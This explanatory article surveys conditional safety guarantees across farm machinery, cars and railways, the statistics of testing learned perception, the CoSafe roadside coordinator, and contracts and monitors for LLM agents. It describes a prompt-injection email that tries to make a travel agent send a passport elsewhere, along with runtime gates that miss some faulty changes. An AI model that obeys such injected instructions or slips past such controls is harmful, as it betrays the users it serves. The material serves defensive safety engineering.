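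For the strictest level, ASIL D, the functional safety assessor must be independent of the department that developed the product, but may work for the same company. The standard does not require a certificate from an outside body, although many suppliers buy one. In Europe, a public authority approves each vehicle type. The car may monitor the voltage while driving, but no software has to check that the supplier's list of assumptions matches the car.

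Railways come closest to a formal system of conditional guarantees. Under EN 50129, the European standard for electronic railway signalling, a supplier can write a safety case for a generic product and list its safety-related application conditions. An axle counter, for instance, detects whether a section of track is empty by counting the axles that enter and leave. One of its conditions may be that staff reset the counter only after confirming that the section is clear. The company that builds the signalling system must show in its own safety case that it fulfils each condition, or pass the condition on to its customer. The condition about resetting will probably become a rule for the railway's staff.

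An independent assessor reviews each safety case. In the European Union, national safety authorities authorise trackside installations, and the EU's railway agency authorises vehicles that run in more than one country. Engineers usually track the conditions in documents or databases. Software can flag unanswered conditions, but people decide whether an answer is adequate.

| Industry | Who approves what | Automatic check of conditions |
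|---|---|---|
| Tractors and implements | An AEF laboratory tests communication, a national authority approves the tractor type, and the baler's manufacturer declares its own machine safe | The machines check AEF certificates, but no safety conditions |
| Car parts developed out of context | The customer's engineers check the supplier's assumptions, an assessor reviews functional safety, and in Europe a public authority approves the vehicle type | None required, though the car may monitor some conditions while driving |
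| Railway signalling | An independent assessor reviews the safety case, and a public authority authorises the installation or vehicle | None required |

The railway rule would need only a small addition to cover ConSerts. It now requires a company to either fulfil a condition or pass it on to somebody who can. A baler's manufacturer can do neither, because it does not know who will own the tractor. The rule would have to allow the manufacturer to let the machines check the condition, provided that they do not run the joint function unless the condition is met. An assessor who allowed this would be approving the checking software as well as the argument, and would need evidence for both.

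## What changes when a partner is a learned model or an AI agent?

Suppose the baler's manufacturer adds a camera and a neural network that looks for people near the machine. The network learned to recognise people from labelled pictures, and nobody specified what it must do with every possible picture. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) says that such systems are hard to analyse for safety because they lack this specification. A ConSert needs a guarantee that is either true or false, but the manufacturer has only an error rate measured under the conditions it sampled.

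### What a test without failures supports

Suppose engineers test the network in 3,000 independent situations with a person near the baler, and it finds the person every time. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be

0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.0497

A network that failed more often would be even less likely to pass. The engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, a baler that met a person ten times an hour could still miss one every 100 hours.

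The trials must be independent, so 3,000 frames from one video of one worker do not count as 3,000 trials. The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the sample. If 1% of 3,000 trials took place in fog, 30 successes in those trials support only the claim that the failure rate in fog is below about 9.5%.

Real test data show how much an average can hide. *CUBICS* reports on a network that looked for people in road pictures:

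| Condition | Found | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 23% |

Because there were only 22 cases in fog, the true share there could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%. An engineer who saw only the average would not know that the network nearly fails in fog, or how little evidence there is about its performance there.

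Engineers can make the guarantee more useful by stating how wrong the network may be. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* describes perception contracts, which define the permitted outputs for each true situation. For a person 5 metres away, the contract might permit any reading from 4 to 6 metres. Engineers then prove that the machine stays safe with every permitted reading, as researchers have done for lane keeping and automated landing.

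The proof leaves open how often the real network gives a reading outside the permitted set. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) concedes that real networks are unlikely to conform completely, and estimates the rate from samples using Hoeffding's inequality. To show with confidence 1 − δ that the true rate is at most ε above the measured one, engineers need

*n* = ln(1/δ) / 2ε²

samples. For 95% confidence and a gap of 0.1 percentage points, that is about 1.5 million. The formula works however many failures occur, but it needs 500 times as many samples as the test without failures.

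Confidence also falls when engineers join several learned components. According to *GenOS* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write code, the error bounds of joined certificates add up, and so do the probabilities that those bounds are wrong. If three components each have a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, the chain's failure rate is below 0.3%, but at only 85% confidence. To claim 0.3% at 95% confidence, engineers would have to test each component about 4,100 times without a failure.

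### Do the inputs resemble the test?

The certificate could guarantee detection only in clear daylight and use the weather as runtime evidence. But the software that judges the weather may itself be learned. Suppose it mistook 42 of the 4,242 clear daytime cases for foggy ones, and the network had detected the person in 27 of them. The detection rate in fog would then appear to be 32 of 64 (50%) instead of 5 of 22 (23%). The stated uncertainty would also fall from 0.083 to 0.030 under the formula that *CUBICS* uses, so the wrong figure would look better supported.

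Weaker statistical assumptions do not remove this demand. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves a limit on how often a monitored AI agent does something unsafe, whatever the distribution of cases. The proof still requires the violations used to set up the monitor to be exchangeable with those that occur in use, which means that shuffling the two groups together would make no statistical difference. A new crop or a dirty lens could break that condition without any sensor reporting it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) conjectures that no system can prove its own confidence scores accurate without labelled data from outside. If that is right, the network cannot prove its scores accurate while the baler is working, because nobody is labelling pictures then.

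The component can change too. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that many applications depend on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. Like any updated software, the updated model is a new instance to qualify, so the certificate should name the model version.

Some safety cases include explicit limits on their claims. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) argue that SimLingo, a driving model that takes instructions in words, is safe enough to use. They state in a context note that it runs in CARLA, a driving simulator, so the claim does not cover real roads.

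### CoSafe: help from the roadside

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *COSAFE*, describe a roadside unit that helps keep automated vehicles safe, including vehicles from different manufacturers. Each vehicle sends the unit its position, speed, planned path and a processed view of its surroundings. The unit combines these with its own sensor data and predicts where all road users will be over the next three seconds. If any vehicles' plans look unsafe, the unit chooses new paths for those vehicles jointly and sends each one its path. All other vehicles follow their own plans.

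The safety invariant, the property that the system tries to preserve at every step, is the absence of four hazards: a collision, a failure to obey a stop signal, a deadlock in which vehicles wait for each other, and a vehicle that stands still for no good reason. As a conditional claim, it reads

(Φ<sub>*t*</sub> ∧ *P* ∧ *M* ∧ *T*) → Φ<sub>*t*+1</sub>

Here Φ<sub>*t*</sub> means that none of the hazards is present at step *t*, *P* that perception is accurate, *M* that the motion prediction is accurate, and *T* that each vehicle follows its assigned path within a limited error. Wang and colleagues say that CoSafe "aims to" preserve the invariant under these conditions, but they do not prove that it succeeds.

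The claim needs at least one more condition, that a safe manoeuvre exists. If vehicles are already too close for any forward movement to resolve the conflict, CoSafe instructs them all to brake. This may leave them in a deadlock, which is one of the four hazards, even though *P*, *M* and *T* are all true. A certificate could address this with two ranked guarantees, "none of the four hazards" and, below it, "no collisions". The lower guarantee would still require that the vehicles have room to stop.

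Wang and colleagues tested CoSafe in CARLA with seven driving systems on 46 routes, each with two to eight automated vehicles among other traffic. Over all seven systems, collisions fell from 371 to 30 and all violations from 492 to 60. For three of the systems they also tested ARGUS, which protects each vehicle separately:

| Protection | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 296 | 14 |
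| ARGUS | 61 | 40 |
| CoSafe | 20 | 8 |

ARGUS prevented most collisions but nearly tripled the deadlocks, because vehicles gave way without knowing what the others would do. In another test with one driving system, giving each unsafe vehicle the path that was best for it alone resulted in 82 collisions, compared with 21 without protection and 2 when paths were chosen jointly. Decisions that are reasonable for each vehicle can make the group less safe.

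These are strong results for the design, but they support no low failure rate on real roads. Even a system with no collision on any of 46 independent routes would support only a rate below about 6% per route. A safety case would need separate evidence for each condition:

| Condition | What engineers must show | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate perception | The unit finds every road user and places each within the safety margin | Miss rates and position errors at the real junction, separately for darkness, rain and blocked views |
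| Accurate prediction | Road users stay within the margin of their predicted paths | Recorded traffic that includes sudden braking and people stepping into the road |
| Bounded tracking error | Vehicles stay within the margin of their assigned paths | Braking and steering tests with different loads and road surfaces |

The margin is a strip that CoSafe adds around each vehicle's outline. It also has to allow for movement between checks, which are a quarter of a second apart. A car at 15 m/s travels 3.75 metres in that time.

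A vehicle manufacturer can give an ordinary guarantee about tracking error, because it can test its own brakes and steering. Perception needs statistical evidence about each manufacturer's software as well as the roadside unit. In the experiments, all seven driving systems used the same software to prepare the views they sent, but real manufacturers would use their own. Prediction is even harder, because no partner can guarantee what a human driver will do. If the unit expects a car to continue at 15 m/s and its driver brakes at 6 m/s², the prediction is wrong by 26 metres after three seconds. Engineers can measure how often people depart from predictions, and the unit can correct itself at the next step, but some risk will remain for an assessor to accept or reject.

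Unlike a ConSert, CoSafe also treats missing information as permission to continue. A vehicle that receives no path follows its own plan, even if a warning was sent and lost. With one driving system, losing 30% of the messages raised collisions from 2 to 3, and a delay of half a second raised them to 6. A certificate should require a fresh message that the plan is safe, and a fallback if none arrives.

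### When the partner is a software agent

An AI agent carries out a task by calling tools, such as a payment service. When agents from different companies work together, each company relies on behaviour it cannot inspect, as with the tractor and baler. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) addresses this with a safety contract: if the policy service supplies valid authorisation data, the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Software checks the agent's tool calls against the contract.

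How firmly such a condition holds depends on where engineers put it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes three levels. If a refund limit appears only in the model's instructions, nothing checks that the model stays within it. If ordinary code rejects larger refunds, the limit no longer depends on the model following its instructions. An agent without access to the refund tool cannot break the limit at all.

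*Proof-Carrying Contracts* builds a whole safety argument on such external control. In its main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. A program called the Airlock controls every tool the agent uses. With each call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call follows these rules whatever the tool does, and the Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct. When the agent receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport elsewhere, no valid proof exists for that call, so the Airlock does not run it.

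The main theorem says that the family's protection holds at every moment of the contract, for any agent, if seven assumptions are true. None of them is about the agent's competence or honesty. Three concern the Airlock's own working: its proof checker is sound, its control routine starts the contract correctly and keeps it within the clauses between calls, and its software runs as specified. The other four reach further:

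| Assumption | Example | Who has to support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | It has no other network connection | The Airlock's provider |
| The model of each tool covers everything the tool can do | A payment may include a fee | The tool's developer and the payment service |
| The records describe the world correctly | A room recorded as held is still held | The operator of the booking software, and the hotel |
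| The clauses give the protection that the parties want | The flight and the hotel are for the same dates | The family and the agency |

The paper arranges these assumptions as an assurance case. The theorem's conclusion is at the top, the assumptions are below it, and each branches into more specific conditions. The parties can deal with a condition in four ways:

- A proof derives it from other stated conditions.
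- A named party takes responsibility for it and has to supply evidence.
- Tests or monitoring make its failure less likely or less harmful.
- The parties accept the risk that it is false.

If the payment service changes its access rules, the parties can follow the assurance case's branches to find which arguments need another review. The assurance case also records who is responsible for a failure, a responsibility that the farm-machinery convention leaves to one manufacturer. But the paper says that accepting responsibility does not replace evidence that a party will keep its guarantee. A hotel's promise to pay for a lost room, for example, is not evidence that it will hold the room.

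The argument can still depend on a learned model through the clauses. The hotel rating comes from a model and a prompt that both parties agreed on beforehand. The proof establishes that this model rated the hotel at least 7, but the family has to judge whether that rating means the hotel is good.

### A contract for the agent's authority

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a runtime assurance contract that decides what an agent may do as evidence changes. He calls it a "normative minimum" for a policy and not a deployed enforcement system. It has six fields:

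| Field | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Autonomy boundary | Whether the policy allows an action, forbids it or requires a review |
| Component eligibility | Which model or tool may do which task |
| Transition policy | The next step, such as act, retry, ask a human or stop |
| Human authority and capacity | Who reviews, by what deadline, and whether they have time |
| Evidence schema | What the system must record at each step |
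| Hard gates | Conditions that must all be true before the agent acts |

Suppose an agent prepares a medication order from an outdated list of the patient's medicines. The order fails the gate that checks for current information, so the agent has to fetch the list again. Another gate then requires a qualified clinician to review the order. If no clinician is available in time, the agent must wait or stop.

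A gate can be true, false or unknown, and only "true" lets the action proceed. An AND gate in a ConSert follows the same rule. Zabolotnii contrasts this rule with a published example that blocks a message when a weighted sum of three risks reaches 0.6. If a message is 85% likely to be asking for a password, that risk adds only 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.38 to the sum, so the message passes if the other risks are low.

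Under the contract, a reviewer's approval applies only to the recorded versions of the inputs, rules and components, and it lapses if any of them changes before the agent acts. This also improves on the approvals in ConSerts, which can remain true after somebody has moved a table.

Gates still cannot catch faults that no detector covers. Zabolotnii had another company's model write 79 faulty file changes without access to the gates, and the gates let 35 through. Some of those 35 were outside what the gates were meant to detect or came from the test set-up. With such cases excluded, the gates missed 16 of 62, about a quarter. A weighted sum with well-chosen settings missed exactly the same cases because it used the same detectors.

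### How these contracts compare with ConSerts

| | ConSert | Proof-carrying contract | Runtime assurance contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the guarantee | Safety experts or an authorised body, after reviewing the argument | The parties sign the contract, and developers supply guarantees for the tools | The organisation responsible for the agent writes the policy |
| How its conditions are checked | Machines match demands with guarantees and keep evaluating runtime evidence | The Airlock checks a proof before each call, and the parties review the other assumptions before signing | Software evaluates every gate before each consequential action |
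| What is proved | Usually nothing formally; engineers argue from evidence that the guarantee follows | The protection follows from the seven assumptions | When a weighted score and the gates make the same decisions, but nothing about safety |
| What is assumed | The argument is sound and the certificate lists every necessary condition | The tools, records and clauses match the real world | The gates are the right ones and their detectors work |

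Who issues a guarantee matters most when the partner is a stranger. Schneider and colleagues say that an independent organisation can issue a ConSert, so a baler's manufacturer has a reason to trust a competitor's certificate. A runtime assurance contract gives an outsider no reason to trust it unless someone else assesses the policy and the detectors. The proof-carrying contract lets both parties verify the Airlock's software, but they still need evidence about the hotel and the payment service. That approach has so far covered only one agent under one contract, which does not show how several agents could rely on each other's guarantees.

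Both agent schemes work mainly by refusing actions, which is safer for a payment than for a moving vehicle. Zabolotnii acknowledges that a refusal can cause harm, for example by delaying medical care. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* requires a control routine that follows the contract's clauses while the agent has no accepted proof. In a platoon, that routine would amount to a degradation cascade and would need the same evidence as one.
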